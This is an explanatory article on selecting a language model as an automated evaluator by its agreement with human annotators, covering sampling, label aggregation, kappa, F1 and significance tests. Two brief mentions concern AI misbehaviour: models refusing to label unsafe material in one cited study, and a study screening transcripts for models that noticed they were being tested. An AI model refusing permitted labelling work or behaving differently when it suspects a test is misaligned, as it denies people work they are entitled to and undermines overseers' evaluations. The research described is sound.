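# Choosing a language model as an automated evaluator by its agreement with human annotators

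## What it means to choose an automated evaluator by human agreement

An automated evaluator is a language model that grades the output of other language models, a job people used to do. Researchers call it an LLM judge, or just a judge. To choose one, a team usually has people grade a sample of outputs, runs several candidate models on the same sample, and keeps the candidate whose grades best match the human ones. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that agreement with people is a central criterion in research on judges.

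A judge's input is text containing grading instructions, the user's question, the answer or answers to grade, and sometimes a reference solution or a list of criteria. Its output is usually a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format, so that a program can extract the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical prompt. It instructs the model to compare two answers for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore their order and length, explain its judgment briefly, and end with a code for the first answer, the second answer or a tie.

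The prompt can greatly affect how well a language model judges answers. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, each with two answers shown in both orders. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 cases. It failed in 6 cases when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a solution it had written separately. Since the same model performed so differently, it makes sense to define a judge as a language model together with its prompt and settings, and to check it against people again whenever the prompt changes.

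Language models can evaluate more text than human annotators, faster and more cheaply. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, add that models do not get tired, and describe how the use of model-made labels has spread to medicine, psychology and social science. Zheng and colleagues paid their human graders $20 for 20 questions. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, list April 2026 prices for 21 judges, from $0.15 to $5.00 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one). At those prices, if a comparison takes 2,000 tokens, the most expensive model processes it for one cent and the cheapest for about a thirtieth of a cent.

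### Five kinds of verdict

An item is one thing to be judged: an answer, an answer together with one criterion, or a pair of answers. Which of these it is depends on the verdict the judge has to return. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, distinguish five kinds:

- Yes or no. Does the reply tell the customer the deadline for a refund?
- A preference between two answers. Reply A is better than reply B, or they tie.
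- An ordered score. The reply gets 4 out of 5 for politeness. (The scores have an order, but the step from 2 to 3 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.)
- A continuous score. A translation gets 87.5 out of 100.
- A label with abstention. The judge can return yes, no or "cannot assess", the last for a reply that breaks off before it reaches the subject of refunds.

The kind of verdict determines which measures of agreement make sense, so a team has to settle it before calculating agreement. In practice, researchers are less explicit about such decisions. Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 recent papers on judges and found that researchers almost never reported their handling of ties, refusals and abstentions as a deliberate choice, although dropping these cases gives a different figure from counting them as "no".

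### The two-by-two table

Suppose a company wants to know how often its support assistant states the refund deadline to customers who ask about refunds. It collects 100 replies. Three annotators, people who label items by the same written instructions, mark each reply yes or no, and their majority vote becomes the reference label, the single label per item against which the company will score a judge. The 100 labelled replies are its validation set. A candidate judge then labels the same replies, with this (invented) result:

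| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: yes | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Reference label: no | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two sides give the same verdict, here (63 + 18) / 100 = 81%. When one side is the reference label, this is also called accuracy. Prevalence is the share of items whose reference label is yes, here 70%. The remaining two cells count the judge's mistakes. "Yes" means that the reply states the deadline, so the 12 false positives are replies that the judge passes although the deadline is missing, and the 7 false negatives are replies that the judge fails although the deadline is there.

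The 81% is hard to interpret alone. A judge with 7 false positives and 12 false negatives would also have 81% agreement, and the company might care a lot about the difference. Agreement also depends on how common each label is, so a program that printed "yes" for every reply would reach 70% on these items. Cohen's kappa deals with this second problem by subtracting the agreement two raters would reach by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

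### Why human labels are the standard

Some tasks need no human labels because a program can run code against tests or compare a numerical answer with the correct one. But a travel blog post or a piece of advice has no answer key. Zheng and colleagues argued that rules for evaluating answers to such open-ended questions are extremely hard to write, and that older metrics, which measure overlap with a reference text, work poorly. They called human evaluation the gold standard for assessing human preferences.

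What agreement with human annotators shows depends on what they were asked to judge. Enough votes from the right people settle which answer people prefer. But when annotators judge whether a summary of a medical paper is accurate, their labels can be wrong, so an evaluator's agreement with them is evidence of its accuracy only to the extent that they are accurate.

The method assumes that annotators are reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch call this assumption tenuous for subjective, open-ended tasks, which is where judges are used most. The method also assumes that annotators have the expertise the task requires. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) found that on graded scores every model they tested correlated better with non-experts than with experts, so a team that buys cheap labels for an expert task may overestimate how well the judge agrees with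 experts. Finally, the method assumes that people and the judge do not make the same mistakes. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that the two can look aligned simply because similar biases affect both.

Zheng and colleagues found that annotators did not hold firmly to some of the labels that GPT-4 disputed. When an annotator's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the annotator GPT-4's explanation. Annotators called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have caught mistakes, or people may have given in to a fluent argument; the results are consistent with both.

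### Three uses that need different evidence

What counts as good agreement depends on how the verdicts will be used. The company might act on single verdicts, for instance by holding back any reply that the judge marks as a fail. It might also use the verdicts to score one assistant ("states the deadline in 70% of replies") or to rank several and keep the best. Researchers call agreement on single verdicts "item-level" and agreement on the scores or order of whole systems "system-level".

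When verdicts are used individually, every mistake matters. In the table above, 12 of the 75 replies that the judge passed lack the deadline, and 7 of the 25 that it failed are fine. If the failed replies were held back, more than a quarter of them would be good.

Percent agreement is a poor guide to choosing a judge that will be used to estimate a score, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. The judge puts the assistant at 75% and the annotators put it at 70%, a gap of five points that comes from 12 false positives minus 7 false negatives. A judge with 20 of each would agree with people on only 60 of the 100 replies and still get the score right, while one with 10 false positives and no false negatives would agree on 90 and overstate the score by ten points. The raw share of yes verdicts is generally a biased estimate of the true share, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge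 Evaluations* (2025) explains. Correcting it requires estimates of how often the judge is right on true yeses and on true noes, from items that both people and the judge have labelled.

A biased judge can still rank systems correctly if its bias is the same for every system. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, changing the judge raised or lowered the systems' average scores but did not change their order. A judge that is lenient towards one system and strict with another can rank them wrongly.

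A judge with weak item-level agreement may still rank systems well, but someone has to check the ranking itself. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. Item-level agreement with the votes was low for all five, with a median kappa of 0.22. They then ranked the nine systems by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. Two judges reached 0.89, with only 2 of the 36 possible pairs of systems in the wrong order. The worst reached 0.17, with 15 wrong pairs. Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for data-visualisation agents, validates its judge separately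 on single rubric items, whole examples and the leaderboard, with a different statistic for each.

### MT-Bench and the origin of the practice

Zheng and colleagues gave the argument from human agreement its familiar form in a 2023 study. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight annotators, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the study recorded a tie if the verdict changed with the order.

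"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" defines agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same vote on a randomly chosen question. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with a human annotator 66% of the time when ties counted, while two humans agreed 63% of the time. Without ties, the figures were 85% and 81%. The paper concludes that a strong model matches human preferences about as well as people match one another, and that it can be used in place of human annotators.

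People still quote the 85%, although these numbers are old (the systems compared included LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B). The 85% covers 859 votes, while the 66% covers 1,343, because more than a third of the comparisons were dropped as ties or order-dependent verdicts. The comparison with humans also slightly favours the model, according to the paper's appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge can therefore exceed human-human agreement without having better judgement than the majority.

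Papers still use this form of argument, even though the model it was made for has been replaced. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.77 between judge and experts on one of its criteria, and a range of 0.62 to 0.88 between pairs of experts. It cites results like this as support for using its judges on the whole benchmark.

The MT-Bench agreement figure has hardly changed. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including the frontier models of April 2026, against its human labels, and all matched between 79% and 85% of the non-tie labels. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with labels for objective correctness, the same judges ranged from 65% to 96%. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by 30 points on JudgeBench but by less than 2 on MT-Bench. The most likely explanation is that MT-Bench's annotators disagree with each other too often for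 any judge to match them much better.

### How far agreement varies between tasks

High agreement with human annotators on MT-Bench is weak evidence of high agreement on a different task. Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench), a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already labelled for tasks such as grammar, toxicity and translation. GPT-4o had the highest average agreement on graded scores and tied for the highest on categorical labels. On categorical labels, its kappa averaged 0.28 and ranged from −0.24 for the safety of chatbot conversations to 0.84 for whether an answer follows an instruction. On graded scores, its Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two raters order the items, averaged 0.50 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.82.

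Some of the worst results arose because models often refused to label unsafe material, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each unusable reply with a random label. Random labels pull kappa towards zero, so they cannot by themselves explain values well below it. The difficulty of the task for people does not explain the spread in scores either. On the factual consistency of summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.72, while single annotators agreed with the pooled human label at 0.74. On one set of dialogue labels, the annotators scored 0.58 and GPT-4o scored 0.05.

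The best model also changed from task to task. In judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, GPT-4o scored 0.34, while Mixtral-8x7B, a much weaker model on average, scored 0.55. All of these models are now old, so the individual scores should not guide a choice today. Bavaresco and colleagues concluded from them that a judge should be validated against human labels for the particular task before it is used, and that advice still applies. Agreement can be far higher on much narrower tasks. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which concerns the accuracy of answers, people agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.80, and the judges that passed its test for human-like agreement scored between 0.78 and 0.82.

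### The order of the steps

Most steps in choosing a judge depend on an earlier one, which gives them a natural order:

1. Decide what the verdicts are for, and which kind of verdict the judge will return.
2. Draw items that resemble the ones the judge will meet in use, and have several annotators label them. There must be enough items to tell the candidates apart.
3. Run every candidate on those items and compute a measure of agreement that suits the verdict.
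4. Compare the result with the annotators' agreement with one another, to see whether it is high enough.
5. Compute it again for easy and hard items separately, since a candidate can owe a high average to a large number of easy ones.
6. Count false positives and false negatives separately, and put a cost on each.
7. Ask what a larger judge would add for its price, and whether it needs to see every item or only those on which a cheaper judge is uncertain.
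8. Look for agreement that rests on a shortcut, such as a preference for longer answers, and repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the items change.

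## Collecting the human labels and testing whether one judge is better than another

How well a validation set represents the judge's future work depends on how a team draws and labels the items. The team can calculate how many items it needs, and the number is usually larger than people expect.

### Drawing the items

The items should come from the deployment mix, meaning the proportions of easy, hard, common and rare items that the judge will meet in use. For the company with the support assistant, the obvious source is last month's log of replies, and a random draw from the log reproduces the mix without further effort. Many teams take whatever is at hand instead. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the common practice: experts rate a convenience sample, researchers compute agreement on it, and a model then does all the later rating alone. Kim would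 have researchers draw the items for human review with known probabilities, so that they can calculate what the sample implies about the items nobody labelled. (Kim also combines the human ratings with the judge's, which can reduce the number of human ratings a study needs.)

A purely random sample contains few rare cases, so a judge can fail on nearly all of them without losing much agreement. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can replace people in checking minimal pairs, pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. In BLiMP, an English collection of such pairs, a checker should flag 5.5% of them. The models matched the majority of human checkers on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the pairs that needed flagging, while a single person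 found 47%. A random sample of 200 pairs would contain about 11 that need flagging, too few to measure the failure with any precision.

The remedy is to draw more of the rare class than its share, and to write down by how much. Suppose the company's log holds 10,000 replies, of which a keyword search finds 500 about gifts, which have their own refund deadline. The company draws 100 of the 500 and 100 of the other 9,500. Each gift reply in the sample then stands for 5 replies in the log, and each of the others stands for 95. These weights have to go into any figure that describes the whole log. Here are two invented judges, with their accuracy on each group:

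| | Gift replies (5% of log) | Other replies (95%) | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 90% | 80% | 89% |
| Judge B | 85% | 86% | 85.5% | 86% |

With the weights applied, A is the better judge for the log as a whole, but a company that forgot them would choose B. The company now also knows that A is poor on gifts, and may decide that this matters more than A's overall result.

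A keyword search works here because the topic shows in the text. Often the only practical way to find rare cases is to use a judge's own verdicts, but then the sample can leave out the cases that judge misses. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had judges look through 352 transcripts for signs that a model had noticed it was being tested. The researchers labelled the 72 transcripts that at least one judge set-up had flagged, and they acknowledge that this leaves out any case that every judge missed. If the model had noticed the test in 5% of the other 280, that would be 14 missed cases, and no candidate's score would fall because of them. Labelling a random 56 of the 280, with a weight of 5 each, would give a rough estimate of the number missed.

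Even deliberate enrichment sometimes yields few examples of a rare label. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, sampled facts by the label its judge had given them. In one collection of meetings, the judge had marked only 12 facts as unsupported, so the researchers took all 12. Enrichment can also serve purposes other than collecting rare cases. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (2026), Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues propose sampling by group to estimate agreement with fewer human labels.

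### Getting independent labels

Annotators and judges should work from the same instructions, since otherwise a disagreement may only mean that they were answering different questions. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labelled 320 responses using the same codebook (a written set of labelling rules) that was in the judge's prompt. Even when the rules are the same, the format of the task can differ. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, annotators assessed one fact at a time, so the researchers ran the judge the same way for the comparison. This made the comparison fair, but the judge assessed facts in batches for the main results, so the researchers validated a slightly different judge from the one they used.

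It helps to try the codebook on 20 or 30 items before the real labelling starts, because gaps in it are hard to repair later. The codebook in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) did not settle one kind of case, and one annotator consistently read it the opposite way from what was intended. The researchers added the missing rule afterwards, but reported the affected labels as not measurable rather than deciding in retrospect who had been right. This seems correct, because deciding the labels at that stage can also decide which judge wins.

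Annotators should not see the judges' verdicts or the names of the models that wrote the answers. The annotators in the study by Zheng and colleagues were often willing to change a vote after reading GPT-4's explanation, so labels collected that way would partly measure how persuasive the judge is. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) hid both the judge's first scores and the models' identities from its annotators, and *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) also hid the outcome of each run. Letting a model write the labels would be worse still because, as *A Judge Should Know What Changed* points out, two models with the same blind spot agree on exactly the cases that both miss.

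Annotators should not discuss items with each other until every label is in. Two people who have discussed an item provide little more information than one, and the team can no longer measure human-human agreement, which it needs to interpret the judge's agreement with humans. The team should save every individual label, with a code for the person who gave it, so that it can compute a majority, a mean or any other summary later. If it saves only the majority, it cannot recover the individual labels.

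A budget of 600 labels can cover 200 items with three labels each, or 600 items with one each. With only one label per item, you can't measure how often people disagree. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a benchmark built on intelligence reports, combined the two approaches. Its three analysts all rated the same 100 items, and each then rated about 50 more alone, which gave 250 items for comparing three candidate judges. The shared items measure how well the analysts agree, and the rest add variety.

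It is often impossible to have the same people label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) note in *AltRA-Test* that crowd workers may stop after a few items, and that checking a long document takes so much time that one person can do only a few. Earlier tests required the same people to label every item, and 11 of the 20 datasets they used did not meet that requirement. When different people label different items, the items should be assigned at random. If one strict annotator labels all the gift replies, it is impossible to tell whether harsh labels come from the annotator's strictness or from the replies themselves.

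### Turning several labels into one

With the individual labels in hand, the team needs one reference label per item. The usual methods are a majority vote, an average, and a ruling by an expert, and they can give different answers. Suppose annotators score replies from 1 to 5 for politeness:

| Scores given | Majority | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
| 1, 1, 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 |
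| 2, 3, 5 | none | 3 | 3.33 |
| 3, 3, 4, 4 | tie | 3.5 | 3.5 |

For the last reply, a judge that answers 3 is wrong if the team rounds the mean up and right if it rounds down. An instruction to "round to the nearest whole number" does not settle this, because software differs in how it rounds halves. Python's built-in function rounds them to the nearest even number, so 3.5 becomes 4 but 2.5 becomes 2, while a spreadsheet rounds 2.5 to 3. It is usually better to leave the mean unrounded and use a measure of agreement that accepts fractions. The second reply has a deeper problem, which is that its mean of 2.33 describes an opinion none of the three annotators held.

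A majority vote suits categorical labels and removes some individual careless errors. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Voting also makes the judge look better relative to individual annotators, much as the comparison with people did in MT-Bench. Two such annotators agree with each other on 68% of items, but an equally accurate judge that errs independently of them agrees with their majority on 74%. In *The Collaboration Tax*, four experts labelled 100 runs of teams of AI agents. On one of four dimensions, the judge's kappa with the experts' majority was 0.707, while the experts' agreement with one another was 0.398. The researchers suggest that this is because voting cancels differences between individual experts.

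Votes can also tie, and how you handle ties changes the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) had four annotators sort 48 responses into three classes. Its main comparison excluded ten responses that a length limit had cut off, on which the annotators barely agreed (kappa 0.14), and three more that split the annotators evenly. On the remaining 35, the judge's kappa with the majority label was 0.70. It was 0.93 on the responses that the annotators labeled unanimously, but those were the ones people found easy. An odd number of annotators prevents ties on yes-or-no questions, though three people can still choose three different classes.

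In expert adjudication, an additional expert reviews an item and its labels and decides which label is right. This makes sense when there is a right answer that most annotators might miss. For example, if the refund deadline is in a quoted email at the bottom of a reply, two hurried annotators may mark it missing while a careful one finds it, and an adjudicator would correct the majority's mistake. Adjudicating only disputed items leaves unanimous mistakes in place, so the expert should also review a sample of unanimous items. Adjudication is much less useful on matters of taste, because it replaces three opinions with one.

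An adjudicator or tie-breaker can also have a stake in the outcome. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the researchers could not recruit a third outside clinician, so one of the paper's authors influenced the majority label. They therefore treated that label as secondary and also compared every judge with each independent clinician. Any team that has kept its individual labels can do the same without collecting new ones. If the same judge agrees best with each annotator and with the majority, the choice of method hardly matters. Otherwise the team has to defend its choice, which is easier if it chose before running the judges.

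### When more than one label is defensible

All of these methods assume that each item has one correct label, which annotators sometimes miss, but some items have no such label. A comment may be toxic in one setting and harmless in another, and a careful person might accept either answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. Annotators disagree on them because they interpret the item differently, because their attention lapses, or because the form allows only one answer when they would accept two.

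Forcing annotators to choose one label when two are reasonable can change which judge wins. Suppose that 80 of 100 replies clearly do or do not state the refund deadline. The other 20 give a deadline "for most purchases", and the annotators think that both yes and no are reasonable. The form allows only one answer, and they always pick no. Judge A gets 78 of the 80 clear replies right and answers yes on the other 20. Judge B gets only 70 of the clear replies right but answers no on the other 20. Measured against the forced labels, B beats A by 90% to 78% because it matches the annotators on every unclear reply. If the annotators had been able to tick both boxes, either answer would have counted as correct on those 20 replies, and A would have won by 98% to 90%.

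Guerdan and colleagues showed that models differ in these habits. They asked commercial models to rate items from 11 tasks, once by picking a single option and once by listing every reasonable option. For the fluency of summaries, they estimated the probability that a model that picked the negative label would also list the positive one as reasonable. The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

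They then tested what happens when a team picks the judge with the best conventional agreement and uses it to filter content or to estimate how common some property is. In one of the fluency comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Picking GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error. On other tasks, the same judge was best by both criteria. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers nine models and reports that judges chosen by conventional agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using lists of reasonable options. The models are old, and the human data were partly simulated. The datasets held only forced choices, so the researchers varied how often people would have accepted a second option. The size of the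 effect in a new project is therefore unknown, but the mechanism does not depend on the particular models.

The easiest fix is to remove the ambiguity from the task. The company could add a rule that a deadline "for most purchases" counts as no, or offer a clearly defined "maybe". Using fewer categories can also help, if the task allows it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, one question had four possible answers, and the judge matched the human label on 44.9% of the items where both human coders agreed. After the researchers merged the four answers into two, it matched on 85.2%.

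When an item is genuinely ambiguous and has to stay that way, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking each annotator for every label they find acceptable. Suppose two of five annotators accept only yes, one accepts only no, and two accept both. Four of the five then accept yes (0.8) and three accept no (0.6). The team runs the judge ten times with the same instruction. If the judge includes yes in nine answers (0.9) and no in four (0.4), its squared distance from the annotators on this item is (0.8 − 0.9)² + (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.05. The judge's score is the average of this distance over all items, and lower is better.

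Asking annotators for every label they consider reasonable takes them more effort than asking for one. But a team that already has many forced choices can collect both kinds of label on a small extra sample to learn how people turn sets into single choices. In experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, 100 such items did almost as well as complete data. A team with only forced choices should at least compare the judge with the whole distribution of human labels. Guerdan and colleagues found that KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, often worked best when measured from the human distribution to the judge's.

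### How far chance moves the figure

Even if every label is correct, a judge's measured agreement depends on which items the team happened to sample. If a judge agrees with the labels on a share p of n randomly drawn items, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly the typical distance between the sample figure and the true one. For 85% agreement on 200 items, it is √(0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

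Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so the 200 would have to become 800. With 50 items the standard error is 5 points, and with 25 it is 7. Some fields have to work with samples about that small. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) covers judges of code in COBOL and other old languages, where experts are scarce, and proposes a separate framework for validating judges with very few labels.

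Here too, enriching a rare class makes the estimate for that class more precise but the overall estimate less precise. In the gift example, the standard error of judge A's accuracy on gifts is 4.6 points with 100 gift replies. It would have been about 14 points with 10, the average number in a random sample. But the standard error of A's weighted accuracy on the whole log rises from 2.2 points to 2.9, because only 100 replies now represent the other 95% of the log. If the company cares mainly about the overall figure, it should enrich less.

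### Comparing two judges on the same items

People often compare two judges by checking whether their intervals overlap. That wastes information when both judges have graded the same items, because the items that both get right, or both get wrong, cannot show which judge is better. Suppose judges A and B grade 200 items with this result:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 155 | 20 | 175 |
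| A wrong | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 165 | 35 | 200 |

A leads by 87.5% to 82.5%. The lead comes entirely from the 30 items where exactly one judge is right, and A is right on 20 of them. If the judges were equally good, each of these items would be like a fair coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, would be 0.099. (This is the exact version of McNemar's test.) Two equally good judges would therefore show a gap of at least five points on these 200 items about one time in ten.

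This result doesn't show that the judges are equal either. The standard error of the difference is 2.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from just below zero to a lead of about 10 points for A. (If the judges had graded two separate samples of 200, the standard error would have been 3.6.) With the same proportions on 400 items, the split would be 40 to 20 and the p-value would be 0.013. If A's true lead is five points and the judges differ on 15% of items, a team needs about 470 items for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items often suffice for their test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, but telling two good judges apart is harder.

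The p-value depends on how often the judges differ as well as on the size of the lead. If A and B had differed on only 10 items and A had matched the human label on all 10, the lead would still be five points, but the p-value would be 0.002. A team therefore can't test the difference from two accuracy figures alone, and should keep each judge's verdict on each item.

The coin-toss calculation works for plain accuracy. For kappa, correlations, or weighted figures from an enriched sample, the general tool is the bootstrap. A program draws 200 items at random from the 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn item keeps both judges' verdicts, its human labels and its weight. The program then computes the difference between the judges and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. With an enriched sample,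 the program should draw separately within each group, as the team did.

### Picking the best of many

The more judges a team compares, the more the top score tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. Suppose ten judges are all truly right on 85% of items, and a team tests them on the same 200 items and picks the highest scorer. Some will score above 85% and others below it by chance. If the judges' errors are independent, the best of the ten scores on average about 1.5 standard errors above its true accuracy, or about 89%. On the next 200 items, its score will most likely fall back towards 85%, even though the judge has not changed.

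Real judges tend to fail on the same hard items, so they share some of the luck and their scores are closer together. If r is the correlation between any two judges' errors, the amount by which the winner looks too good is multiplied by √(1 − r). If any two of the ten judges differ on 30 of the 200 items, as A and B did, the correlation is about 0.4, and the winner looks about 3 points too good instead of 4.

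Ten judges also form 45 pairs, and with a threshold of 0.05 about two of those pairs would look different by luck alone. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) shows how to allow for this. The researchers tested whether correcting for each judge's strictness in marking essays would change the ranking of the judges. They estimated the corrections on one half of the essays and applied them to the other half, and 16 of the 66 pairs of judges changed places. The largest reversal was 0.029 on their scale of agreement. When they shuffled the data so that only chance was at work, the largest of the 66 had to exceed 0.107 to count as unusual, so they concluded that they could not show any effect on the ranking.

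Choosing the most accurate judge on a set of pairs also biases comparisons with other methods on those pairs in its favor. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the median verdict of three language models with the most accurate single judge, and noted that this judge had an advantage because the researchers had chosen it on the same pairs. The median trailed it by up to 12.8 points. Selection alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large, but a gap of two or three points would have been very weak evidence that the single judge was better.

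Each version of a judge's prompt is also a candidate. Someone who rewrites the prompt 30 times and keeps the version that agrees best with the same 200 labels has chosen among 30 judges. Omar and colleagues tried up to five prompting techniques on 201 combinations of a model and a dataset. The best single technique passed their replacement test in 83 combinations, and at least one technique passed in 95. Some of the 12 extra passes may reflect prompts that suit a particular task and others may be luck, but it is impossible to distinguish them using results on the same items.

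For this reason, a team needs different items for tuning the prompt, choosing among the judges and estimating how good the chosen judge is. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* used only two samples, with 540 labelled items for tuning and 108 held out. It tuned the prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran the final version with that model and four alternatives on both samples, and chose Kimi K3. The held-out items protect against a prompt that fits the tuning sample too closely. But if they also help to decide which judge is chosen, that judge's score on them is biased slightly upward, and an unbiased estimate would need a third sample.

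The refund company might label 500 replies and use 100 to tune the prompt, 200 to choose the judge and 200 to estimate the chosen judge's agreement with the human labels. Replies from one conversation should all go into the same part, because near-copies of a tuning reply make a later test too easy. The test must also exclude any reply used as an example in the prompt. If there are too few labels for three parts, the team can divide the replies into five groups, tune and choose on four, score the winner on the fifth, and repeat until each group has served as the test. The average score describes the procedure of tuning and choosing, since each round may pick a different judge.

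### Several criteria on one item

So far each item has had one verdict. Suppose instead that the company grades 50 replies on four criteria each: whether the reply states the deadline, names the right form, is polite and answers in the customer's language. The resulting 200 verdicts contain less information than verdicts on 200 separate replies would, because a judge that misreads a reply may get several of its criteria wrong at once. The standard error of 2.5 points would therefore be too small.

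The standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the number of verdicts per item and r is the correlation between the judge's errors within an item. For four criteria (m = 4) and r = 0.3, the factor is about 1.4, which raises the standard error to 3.5 points. The 200 verdicts then carry as much information as about 105 independent ones. If the errors within each reply were perfectly correlated, the 200 verdicts would carry no more information than one verdict on each of the 50 replies.

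Rao and Callison-Burch recommend handling this with a bootstrap that draws whole items. Each time a reply is drawn, all four of its verdicts come with it, so the resampled data keep the clusters of mistakes found in the real data. When several items share a prompt, the bootstrap should likewise draw whole prompts. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* did this when it computed the uncertainty of its clinicians' agreement.

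The way to resample also depends on what the agreement figure averages over. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of an easy criterion that 80% of items meet, on which the judge has a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that 5% of items meet, on which it has a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the verdicts gives a kappa near 0.85, while averaging the two criteria gives 0.55. A third option is to reduce each item's verdicts to a single pass or fail and compute agreement on that, but the result then depends on the rule for passing. They advise reporting all three if there are more than a handful of criteria. The pass-or-fail figure is the relevant one if the company holds back whole replies, while the figures for each criterion are more useful for deciding which part of the judge's prompt to rewrite.

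## Measuring agreement on yes-or-no verdicts

Once every item has a reference label and a verdict from the judge, four counts summarize how the yes-or-no answers compare. True positives (TP) are items where the label and the verdict are both yes, and true negatives (TN) are items where both are no. The judge's mistakes are false positives (FP), where only the verdict is yes, and false negatives (FN), where only the label is yes. All the usual coefficients are calculated from these four counts, but different coefficients can rank the same two judges in opposite orders.

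### The basic measures

Rao and Callison-Burch work through a table of 100 items with TP = 40, FN = 10, FP = 20 and TN = 30. The accuracy is (40 + 30)/100 = 0.70. Three other measures use only part of the table:

- Precision is the share of the judge's yeses that are right: TP/(TP + FP) = 40/60 = 0.67.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the true yeses that the judge finds: TP/(TP + FN) = 40/50 = 0.80. (The matching share for noes, TN/(TN + FP), is specificity, here 0.60.)
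- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) = 80/110 = 0.73.

F1 leaves out the true negatives, so it depends on which answer the team calls "yes". The refund company's judge, with 63 true positives, 7 false negatives, 12 false positives and 18 true negatives, has an F1 of 0.87. If the company had asked whether the deadline is missing, the same verdicts would give 0.65. A program that printed "yes" for every reply would get 0.82 on the original question.

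Cohen's kappa uses all four cells. In Rao and Callison-Burch's table, the annotators' labels are yes on 50% of the items and the judge's verdicts are yes on 60%. If the verdicts were independent of the labels, both would be yes on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of items and both no on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so chance agreement is 0.50. The observed agreement of 0.70 is 0.20 above chance, and perfect agreement would be 0.50 above chance. Kappa is the first difference divided by the second, κ = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance) = 0.20/0.50 = 0.40.

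Their second table has a rare label: TP = 5, FN = 5, FP = 0, TN = 90. Accuracy is 0.95, chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.86)/0.14 = 0.64. A program that always answers no finds none of the yeses, but its accuracy is 0.90, only five percentage points below that of the judge, which finds half of them. The program's chance agreement is also 0.90, so its kappa is 0.

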